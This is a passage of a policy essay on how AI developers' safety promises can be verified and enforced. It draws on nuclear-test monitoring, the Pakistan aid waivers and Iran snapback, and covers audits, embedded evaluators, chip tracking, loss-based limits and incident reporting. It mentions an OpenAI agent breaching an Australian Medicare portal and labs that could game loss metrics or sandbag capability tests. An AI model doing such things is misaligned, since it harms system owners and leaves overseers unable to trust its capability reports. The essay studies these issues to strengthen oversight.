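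In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a zero-yield standard and had not affirmed the zero-yield language. Russia denied breaking its moratorium. Kimball (2019), in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*, argues that there is no real disagreement about definitions, since all five recognised nuclear powers have publicly accepted a ban without any threshold. The chief American negotiator had testified under oath that Russia accepted a ban on hydronuclear tests.

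Kimball is right about the public record, but it doesn't show that every laboratory applies the same rule. The wording also differs. China's negotiator spoke in 1996 of explosions that release nuclear energy, and even a chain reaction that dies out releases a little. A state could exploit the difference in a sealed chamber, where no outside seismometer would detect the reaction.

Neutron detectors beside the experiment could show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's experiments with radiation detectors. Kimball also wants more seismic stations near the old test sites. The stations should come first, because they would help detect tests with yields of tens or hundreds of tonnes, which are much more important militarily than hydronuclear tests. Both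 measures need the host's consent, so they would add to outside monitoring without replacing it.

### What makes a promise verifiable from outside

A state that has promised not to test nuclear weapons cannot contain the physical signal from a large explosion, which sends waves through the whole planet. Signing an export licence or training an AI model produces no comparable signal for foreign sensors to record.

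It helps if the government that made the promise doesn't control the sensors. The Soviet Union could switch off the American seismometers in Kazakhstan but not those in Norway. It also helps if several governments receive the same data. In 2026 the CTBTO and NORSAR could examine the American claim for themselves, so no single government could decide what the signal meant.

The parties need a definition of the banned act that everyone applies in the same way. A promise of "no nuclear explosion" clearly rules out testing a 10-kiloton bomb, but parties could dispute whether it rules out a test that releases only as much nuclear energy as a few grams of TNT. They should name the measurement that would show whether someone had broken the promise.

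The promise can ban all tests, but the parties should agree on the smallest test that monitors can reliably identify and on what happens when they record something smaller. For example, a waiver could end after a confirmed test and require its holder to admit experts within 30 days of an ambiguous event. Without the inspection requirement, the authority would have to either ignore such an event or punish a state that may be innocent.

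The waiver for India has the first two of these features but not the others, and even the first has limits. On 13 May 1998 India announced that it had tested two devices of less than a kiloton each, and seismologists abroad detected neither. India still hosts none of the CTBTO's stations. If it held another test that small and did not announce it, the suppliers might never know that India had broken the promise behind their waiver.

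## Checking what an AI developer has promised

Most of the evidence of whether an AI developer has kept a promise is in the developer's own computers and files, or in the memories of its staff. Heavy use of computing leaves traces with chip suppliers and power companies, but almost nobody outside the company can see how managers decide whether a model is safe.

Whether a promise can be checked depends as much on its wording as on the checker's access. For each of six kinds of promise, the table gives one version that an outsider with access could test and one that nobody could test.

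| Subject | Checkable wording | Uncheckable wording | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | "We will use no more than 10^26 operations on any one model, counting all later training." | "We will scale responsibly." | Chip inventories, usage logs, suppliers' sales records, electricity use |
| Capability | "We will not release a model that scores above the listed limits in tests run by the regulator's evaluators." | "Our models will not be dangerous." | Tests of the finished model, with its safeguards switched off |
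| Safeguards | "We will withdraw the model if five outside experts, given 40 hours each, get it to complete any task on a sealed list." | "We will maintain robust safeguards." | Repeated attacks by outsiders |
| Security of model weights | "No employee can copy the weights alone, and an outside team will try to steal them every year and report to the regulator." | "We follow industry-leading security practices." | Access logs, attempted break-ins |
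| Internal conduct | "For 30 days after training a model, we will not use it to help build its successor." | "We put safety first." | Usage logs, staff interviews, evaluators on site |
| Incident reporting | "We will tell the regulator and the owner of any affected system within 72 hours." | "We will be transparent about significant incidents." | Victims' records, staff, the developer's logs |

The promise about safeguards sets a number of hours because a high refusal rate can make a model sound safer than it is. If attempts are independent, somebody who tries 1,000 different phrasings on a model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63).

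### What companies' own documents show

The White House commitments of 2023 came with no agreed way to check whether companies had kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, four researchers tried to do so using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They scored 16 companies, including Apple, which signed a year after the first group.

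The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with the other two.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

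Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic's documents mentioned a programme against insider threats. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits the individual scores it describes. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero. That is surprising, because companies that offer rewards have reason to publicise them to attract reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

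Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of them made no models that generate either and met the commitment by default. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

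The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. A company may score zero for security because it is careless or because it has good reason to keep its defences secret, and it may earn a point for a statement that nobody has verified. The researchers acknowledge that the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have done the same things without them. The researchers recommend that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment. An authority granting an exemption should also ask the company to declare its practices beforehand, so that the authority can see what changed.

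A low score is a poor reason to take an exemption away, but it does show an authority where to ask for access.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, sets out what that access should include. Auditors would examine the inside of models, the training process, how the company allocates computing power and its records of safety decisions. They would also interview staff. To protect its secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a confidentiality agreement.

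The paper distinguishes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

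This gap is significant for conditional exemptions because the holder may gain a lot by cheating. If Marram, the hypothetical lab, secretly rented extra chips to exceed its limit of 10^26 operations, a level 2 audit could miss them. Its regulator would therefore need chip suppliers' records even after the audit.

The paper also warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. To keep auditors independent, it proposes that they disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

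A bill in the US Congress would turn some of these ideas into law. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It would create two kinds of check:

- A developer that had taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own published safety framework.
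- A developer that had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework was good enough.

The second check is important because a company with a weak framework can pass the first simply by following it.

The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and would have to describe any limits on its access. It would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad report. If it learned that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have to report that within seven days. The annual auditor would be in a weaker position, because the developer would receive the auditor's report first and pass on a redacted copy.

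The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it found that:

- the verifier's plan for assessing developers was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it had departed from the plan seriously enough to impair its work
- a change had compromised its independence from the AI industry
- models it had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of protection against catastrophe
- new technology had made its methods obsolete
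- it had neglected its other duties under the Act

The most valuable ground for revoking a licence is the one about failed models, because it ties a verifier's licence to results. A verifier could keep its licence after such a failure if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This rewards verifiers for reporting problems, but it may also tempt them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness. Verifiers would have little to lose besides the licence, since the bill would shield them from most lawsuits.

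Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system, expects competition to improve verifiers' methods. But as in California's original SB 813, each developer would choose its own verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill calls for rules on conflicts of interest, but few companies have spent $10 billion on AI, so a verifier might get most of its income from one of them, which would make it hard to be strict. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers itself.

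The bill's standard is also loose. It accepts protection if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could disagree widely about whether they do. An authority granting an exemption should ask its verifier narrower questions, such as whether Marram exceeded its limit. The bill is still far more specific than the audit pledge in the White House accord.

### Evaluators inside the company

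The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would be at the company all the time, with access like an employee's. An auditor who visits twice a year, by contrast, mostly sees what the company has prepared. The evaluators would come from an outside organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods produce the behaviour it intends. The proposal is based on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

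According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expects evaluators to check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Checking at that level is probably the best way to verify promises about internal conduct. If a lab promises to wait 30 days before using a new model to build its successor, an evaluator who reads the same message channels as the engineers has a good chance of noticing a breach. An annual auditor would have to find the breach in the logs, if the lab kept them.

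By early December, OpenAI had followed up its own promise to admit evaluators by announcing that it would allow what thezvi, in *AI #197*, called "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

METR had already tried something similar at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, as well as forecasts for future models. According to METR's account of the terms, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

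Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that this left the public relying on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. These terms were reasonable for a public report but would be inadequate for an exemption. A regulator can keep evidence confidential, so evaluators should be free to show it everything they find without asking the company first.

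The exemption should be conditional on the evaluators' presence and specify who appoints them and what they may see. Replacing them every couple of years would also help, because evaluators who share an office with a team for long enough may begin to excuse its mistakes.

### Tracking chips and limiting training

Limits on computing are easier to check from outside, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty based on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, and want the United States and China to lead a coalition to stop its development. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor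 those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no approval.

The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about 4 × 10^24 operations. The checks would work in four steps:

1. Governments find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, intelligence, inspections and tips from whistleblowers.
2. They track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can smuggle them out of the system.
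3. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.
4. Inspectors with continuous access check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this work.

The limit of 16 chips fits the thresholds fairly well. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and the owner gets 40% of that speed, as Marram does, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but nearly five years to reach 10^24. Somebody with one hidden cluster of this size could carry out a run that should have been monitored, but could hardly carry out a banned one. A hundred such clusters working together could in theory reach 10^24 operations in 18 days, although slow connections between them would make the run take longer.

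The bigger problem is that any fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better ones. Verifying that restriction would be far harder than counting chips, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Training is also getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, so much of the computing goes into running the model.

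Figures Anthropic released in December 2026 suggest how far a fixed threshold can fall behind. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Marram could keep its promise and still train a model with as much computing as Anthropic used for most of those models.

The same threshold defines a frontier model in the FRONTIER Act, so most of those Claude models would fall outside the definition. The bill would let officials raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, which is the wrong way round if algorithms keep improving. Its definition is better than Marram's promise in one respect, since it expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Marram's regulator should copy that wording, set a lower limit and reserve the right to reduce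 it every year.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring what a model has learned instead of the computing that went into it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes limits based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

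A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The usual score is the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. A later OpenAI model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The proposal did not set an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

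Loss has an advantage over a threshold on computing power because it also falls when a lab finds a better algorithm for the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi), a METR employee, speaking personally, calls loss a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, for roughly this reason.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It does not register what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI's own older models illustrate this:

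| Model | Loss | Anthropic's score for general capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, which is one reason the proposal mentions other measurements.

Kaplan also objected that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

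The remaining objection is the most serious for verification. With almost no effort or expense, a lab could change how it trains a model so that the loss gets worse but the model stays just as capable. For example, a model that gives the correct next token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If the lab makes the model less confident in all its predictions, so that the correct token gets only 40%, the loss rises to 0.92. The model still ranks the possible tokens in the same order, and the lab can restore its confidence later by changing a single setting. An evaluator with access to the model could catch this trick by readjusting the confidence before measuring the loss. A subtler change made during training would be harder to undo.

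Labs' scores are also hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. One splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.92, while the other splits it into 1,700 and scores 0.71. A rule against going below 0.8 per token would stop only the second. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to dislike the proposal, though that does not weaken the example of o3.

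Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve the token problem, but OpenAI measured its models on internal code, which outsiders cannot use to check the result. A regulator could keep a secret collection of recent text and have evaluators run every lab's models on it.

Kaplan would track loss, a model's capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. IT之家 adds that the plan includes embedded auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. These measures cover much more than loss alone, but a lab can also lower a capability score by giving the model too little time on a test or by training it to fail, and any upper limit on capability gives the lab a reason to do so.

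The best defence against a lab hiding a strong model is to set separate limits on computing, loss and tested capability, and to treat crossing any one of them as a breach. The lab would then have to falsify several kinds of evidence consistently while evaluators were on site.

### Reporting incidents: the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, at least 63 days later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Officials who do not know about a breach cannot search their own systems for further damage or decide whether to warn patients.

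The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had good reason to believe that one had occurred. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, such a rule would have required a report by early July at the latest. The deadline would have helped much less if OpenAI discovered the breach only in late August, because the 72 hours start only when the developer knows about the incident. A reporting promise should therefore also require the developer to keep records of what its agents do and review them regularly.

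A deadline also has to cover the right events. The bill's list includes stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, certain kinds of deception and "loss of control" of a model, a term the bill does not define. OpenAI could have argued that it had not lost control of an agent that its staff could still switch off. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, would have helped even less, because it counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. A much clearer trigger would be any unauthorized entry by a developer's model into another party's system, however small the damage.

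Who received the report might have made the biggest difference. The FRONTIER Act would send it to the US Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could ask for copies. The bill would not require anyone to tell the system's owner or a foreign government, so OpenAI could have reported on time without Australia knowing. A promise to tell the owner is also easier to verify, because the owner has its own records. If the owner finds an intrusion by an AI agent that the developer never mentioned, that is good evidence of a broken promise.

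A whistleblower route matters when managers know about an incident but don't want to report it. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, and an employee could use that channel. But officials would be required to review only developers' reports and could ignore the public's, and the bill has no section protecting employees from retaliation. If an engineer at OpenAI had known of the breach in June and had a safe way to report it, Australia might have learned of it within days. Embedded evaluators with a right to contact the regulator would have provided a second route.

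For Marram, a clause that covers all of this could read:

> If a model operated by Marram enters a computer system without the owner's permission, Marram will notify the regulator, the owner and the cybersecurity agency of the owner's country within 72 hours after any employee or contractor learns of it. Marram will keep its agents' activity logs for two years and review them every week. Any employee, contractor or evaluator may report such an entry directly to the regulator. Marram will not punish them or enforce a confidentiality agreement against them for doing so.

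The deadline starts when "any employee or contractor" learns of the event, because a company could otherwise postpone the deadline by keeping the news from senior managers. The weekly review limits the delay when nobody has noticed anything, but only if Marram's staff can recognise an intrusion in the logs.

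## Penalties and withdrawal of the exemption

If evaluators catch Marram in a forbidden training run, that alone will not deter other labs, which will also want to know whether the regulator acted and how much Marram lost.

### When a breach pays

For a company that cares only about money, breaking a promise does not pay if

p × q × L > G

Here p is the chance that somebody detects the breach, q is the chance that the authority then acts, L is the loss it imposes, and G is the gain from the breach.

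Suppose Marram would gain $500 million from a forbidden model and has a 40% chance of being caught. If its regulator acts on a quarter of the breaches it discovers, Marram runs a 10% risk of punishment, so the loss from punishment, L, has to exceed $5 billion to deter it. If the regulator acts on 80% of them, the risk is 32%, and a loss of about $1.6 billion is enough.

Few regulators can impose a loss of $5 billion. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. If a breach carries a 10% risk of that fine, the fine deters only breaches worth less than €60 million. A company also can't lose more than it has. If Marram is worth $2 billion, no fine will deter it while q is a quarter, so the regulator has to raise p or q.

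The exemption is part of L, but it loses value as its term runs out. If it is worth $40 million a month to Marram, revocation costs Marram $960 million with two years left and only $80 million with two months left. A regulator that relies on revocation alone will have the least influence just before the exemption expires, unless Marram expects its record to count when it applies again.

The formula assumes that someone at the company weighs a breach before committing it. Fines for negligence are still useful for honest mistakes such as Microsoft's, because they give companies a reason to check their own compliance.

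### Repeated checks and false alarms

If each check has a chance d of finding a continuing breach, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of n checks finds it is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If each check has a 20% chance of finding the breach, five checks together have a 67% chance. With q at 80%, moving from one such check to five cuts the loss needed to deter Marram from about $3.1 billion to about $0.9 billion, and adding checks is usually easier than tripling a fine.

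The checks have to be independent of one another, though. If Marram keeps its extra chips in somebody else's building, inspectors will find no more in five visits to Marram's own data centre than in one.

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 exemption holders and 2% are in breach. Its test detects 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant holders.

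| | In breach | Complying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Alarms | 18 | 49 | 67 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are real. If the regulator revoked an exemption after every alarm, it would punish nearly three honest companies for each one that cheated.

The regulator should investigate first. A second, independent test of the same quality, applied to the 67 companies already flagged, would flag about 16 of the cheats and two or three of the honest companies, so about 87% of the companies flagged twice would be cheats. But the two tests together would catch 81% of all cheats, compared with 90% for the first test alone.

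Punishing honest companies also weakens deterrence, because it makes honesty less rewarding. If f is the chance that a complying company sets off an alarm that the authority takes for a real breach, the condition becomes

(p − f) × q × L > G

With p at 40%, q at 80% and f at 10%, the loss needed to deter Marram rises from $1.6 billion to about $2.1 billion. A company that expects to lose its exemption whatever it does has little to lose by cheating. Foreign chipmakers in China lost their exemptions in 2025 without any alleged breach.

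### A model that punishes only broken pledges

A regulator must also decide whether to treat a developer that breaks a safety promise more harshly than one that never made one. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy those who do well.

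In the model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and is slower. In the main example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, but it carries a risk, r, of a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if 1.5 × (1 − r) is more than 1, or r is below about 33%. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, so unsafe work spreads until r reaches 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%.

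| Risk of disaster | Best for the developers as a group | What spreads without penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

A regulator is needed only in the cases in the middle row. When punishment is effective and takes few resources, punishing all unsafe work also suppresses the unsafe work in the top row, which is beneficial in the model. The regulator could avoid this if it knew the risk in advance, but with a new technology it often doesn't.

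Han and colleagues therefore let developers make a pledge before the race. The pledge to work safely takes effect only if both developers agree, and either can refuse without penalty. There are five strategies:

- pledge, and work safely if the other developer pledges too
- do the same, and also punish a partner that cheats
- pledge and then cheat
- refuse and work unsafely
- refuse but work safely anyway

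Punishment slows the cheat down, and it also slows the developer that inflicts it. In a second version an outside institution does the punishing.

When the risk was low, developers that openly refused to pledge came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, developers that pledged and punished those that broke their pledges did best. At higher risks, most developers worked safely without a pledge. The pledges therefore reduced unsafe work where it was harmful and had little effect on it where it was useful in the model. Some cheats survived when punishing them slowed the punisher just as much, and halving the institution's penalty weakened the results in the middle range.

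The pledge works partly because developers that are willing to pledge will race unsafely against any rival that refuses, so the rival gains no advantage over them by refusing. This would be an alarming way to enforce safety in a real AI race, but Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety in a variant where these developers always work safely.

The model's assumptions limit what a regulator can learn from it. In the model, a partner or institution that punishes always notices cheating and always acts, so p and q are both 1. A disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can be worth taking. If the public were harmed too, the top row of the table would shrink and might disappear. Developers also work either safely or unsafely, with nothing in between, which *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game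 Theory* (2022) acknowledges is a simplification.

The pledge in the model is mutual, whereas a developer makes a unilateral commitment alone. A conditional exemption also treats refusal differently from the model, because a developer that makes no promise stays under the ordinary rule. This is safer when nobody knows the risk. The model gives some support to punishing a broken promise more heavily than an open refusal, but it is a poor argument for leaving developers unregulated if they refuse to make one.

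### Pakistan: a known breach and no penalty

In the 1980s the United States had good evidence that Pakistan was breaking its nuclear promises, but kept sending aid. In the formula, p was high and q was close to zero.

The Symington amendment of 1976 barred US aid to any country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that began enriching uranium for weapons. President Carter's administration suspended aid to Pakistan in 1979 after discovering its enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to pass supplies to the Afghan resistance. The Reagan administration and Congress agreed on a five-year waiver for Pakistan, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). One condition was that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon.

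Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, also gave assurances that his country would not develop a nuclear bomb. In July 1982 an American envoy, Vernon Walters, showed Zia evidence that Pakistani agents were having weapon components made abroad. Zia conceded that the information "must be true" and then denied everything, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. By December, Secretary of State George Shultz was telling Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances".

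#### Drawing a line without a threat

In 1984 American officials tried to get a more precise promise from Pakistan, to enrich uranium to no more than 5%, which is enough for power reactors but far too little for a bomb. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes a dispute over what Reagan should threaten. Kenneth Adelman, head of the government's arms control agency, wanted Reagan to say plainly that aid would end if Pakistan exceeded that limit. Reagan's letter instead warned that exceeding it would have "the same implications" as other steps he had discussed with Zia.

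Zia replied that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device. He did not mention the 5% limit, and he expressed "misgivings about the value of unilateral gestures", because India had rejected his proposal for mutual inspections.

#### The yearly certificates

Congress then tried to force the president to decide. In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others proposed continuing aid only if the president certified that Pakistan neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The White House and its allies secured a weaker version, named after Senator Larry Pressler, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Reagan (1986), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, made this certification in one sentence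 that repeated the words of the law.

The word "possess" made certification far easier than it would have been under Glenn's version. Pakistan could enrich uranium, buy components and design a bomb, and as long as it had not assembled one, a president could argue that it did not possess one. Pressler (1995), in *Pakistan and the F-16's*, later ridiculed this argument, saying that by its logic Pakistan could own hundreds of weapons if it left the last screw on each casing loose.

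Evidence of a breach became public in July 1987, when US customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy beryllium, which is used in nuclear bombs, and special steel for the Kahuta plant. A few weeks later, an American official, Michael Armacost, told Zia that Kahuta had apparently enriched uranium to more than 90%. Zia answered that the United States "will have to accept my word". The year before, Pakistani officials had refused independent verification as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

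On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez. The same day, Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, arguing that aid was the best way to dissuade it from acquiring one.

A second law, the Solarz amendment, required the United States to end aid to a government if it or its agents illegally tried to obtain American material for a bomb. In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the law applied and immediately waived it for national security reasons.

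Representative Jim Leach had predicted this at a hearing in July 1987. He said the Solarz amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable", and suggested a partial cut in aid instead. More generally, if a penalty would also hurt the authority that imposes it, increasing L can reduce q. Suppose an authority has a 40% chance of detecting a breach. If it would impose a $5 billion penalty for one in ten of the breaches it detects, the expected cost to the holder is $200 million. If it would impose a $2 billion penalty for eight in ten, the expected cost is $640 million.

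Reagan had milder options. In November 1987 Adelman had suggested invoking the Solarz amendment but delaying the waiver decision until January, which would have worked like a suspension and given Pakistan a reason to change its conduct in the meantime. Congress took a similar step when it let the waiver of the Symington amendment expire, which temporarily stopped new aid. It later renewed the waiver for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan wanted.

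#### The refusal of 1990

President George H. W. Bush signed another certificate in October 1989 (Bush (1989), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*). In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, he could no longer do so, and most aid stopped. Pakistan did not receive 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered, including 17 it had paid about $650 million for.

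Pressler credits the aid cut-off with persuading Pakistan to stop producing highly enriched uranium, which $5 billion of aid had not achieved. He had an interest in defending his own law, and other pressures may have contributed. Even if he is right, the penalty came when Pakistan could already build a bomb, and Pakistan tested several in 1998.

The aid served its main purpose by helping the resistance that drove the Soviet army out of Afghanistan. Pakistan also kept the clearest condition by not testing a nuclear device during the 1980s. But Pressler gives other reasons for this restraint. Pakistan probably had a design that China had already tested, and it had little bomb material to spare.

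The yearly certificate was supposed to prevent inertia by ending aid unless the president acted. It had little effect while the president wanted aid to continue, but a large one once he needed Pakistan less. How strictly an exemption that expires unless renewed is applied therefore depends on who decides on renewal.

### Iran: snapback

Snapback is meant to raise q by making the rule return if the authority does nothing. The best-known example is in the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran's promises came out of years of negotiation, so they were not a unilateral commitment, but the deal's voting rule could work just as well for an exemption based on one.

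Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and accept intrusive inspections, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. Normally the council needs at least nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran after a breach. The resolution got around this by changing what the council would vote on:

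1. A participant in the deal notifies the council that it believes another participant is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the relief from sanctions.
3. If it adopts none, the old sanctions return.

A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution in the second step. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto".

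#### How it worked in 2025

Britain, France and Germany sent their notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to support extending the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its stockpile of enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. On 9 September Iran signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA, but the three countries considered it insufficient.

On 19 September, four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Nine voted against and two abstained, so the resolution would have failed even without a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). According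 to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions returned on 27 September (United Nations).

The voting rule worked well. Russia and China could have blocked new sanctions under the normal procedure, but the rule prevented them from keeping the earlier sanctions relief in place.

Sanctions took much longer to return than the 30-day procedure suggests. France told the council that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019, but nobody gave a notice that led to the return of sanctions until six years later. The three European countries had diplomatic reasons to wait, since giving notice would probably end the deal. They acted seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire, when they would have lost the power to do so. Snapback makes the steps after a complaint automatic, but it still depends on a participant being willing to complain.

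#### The objections

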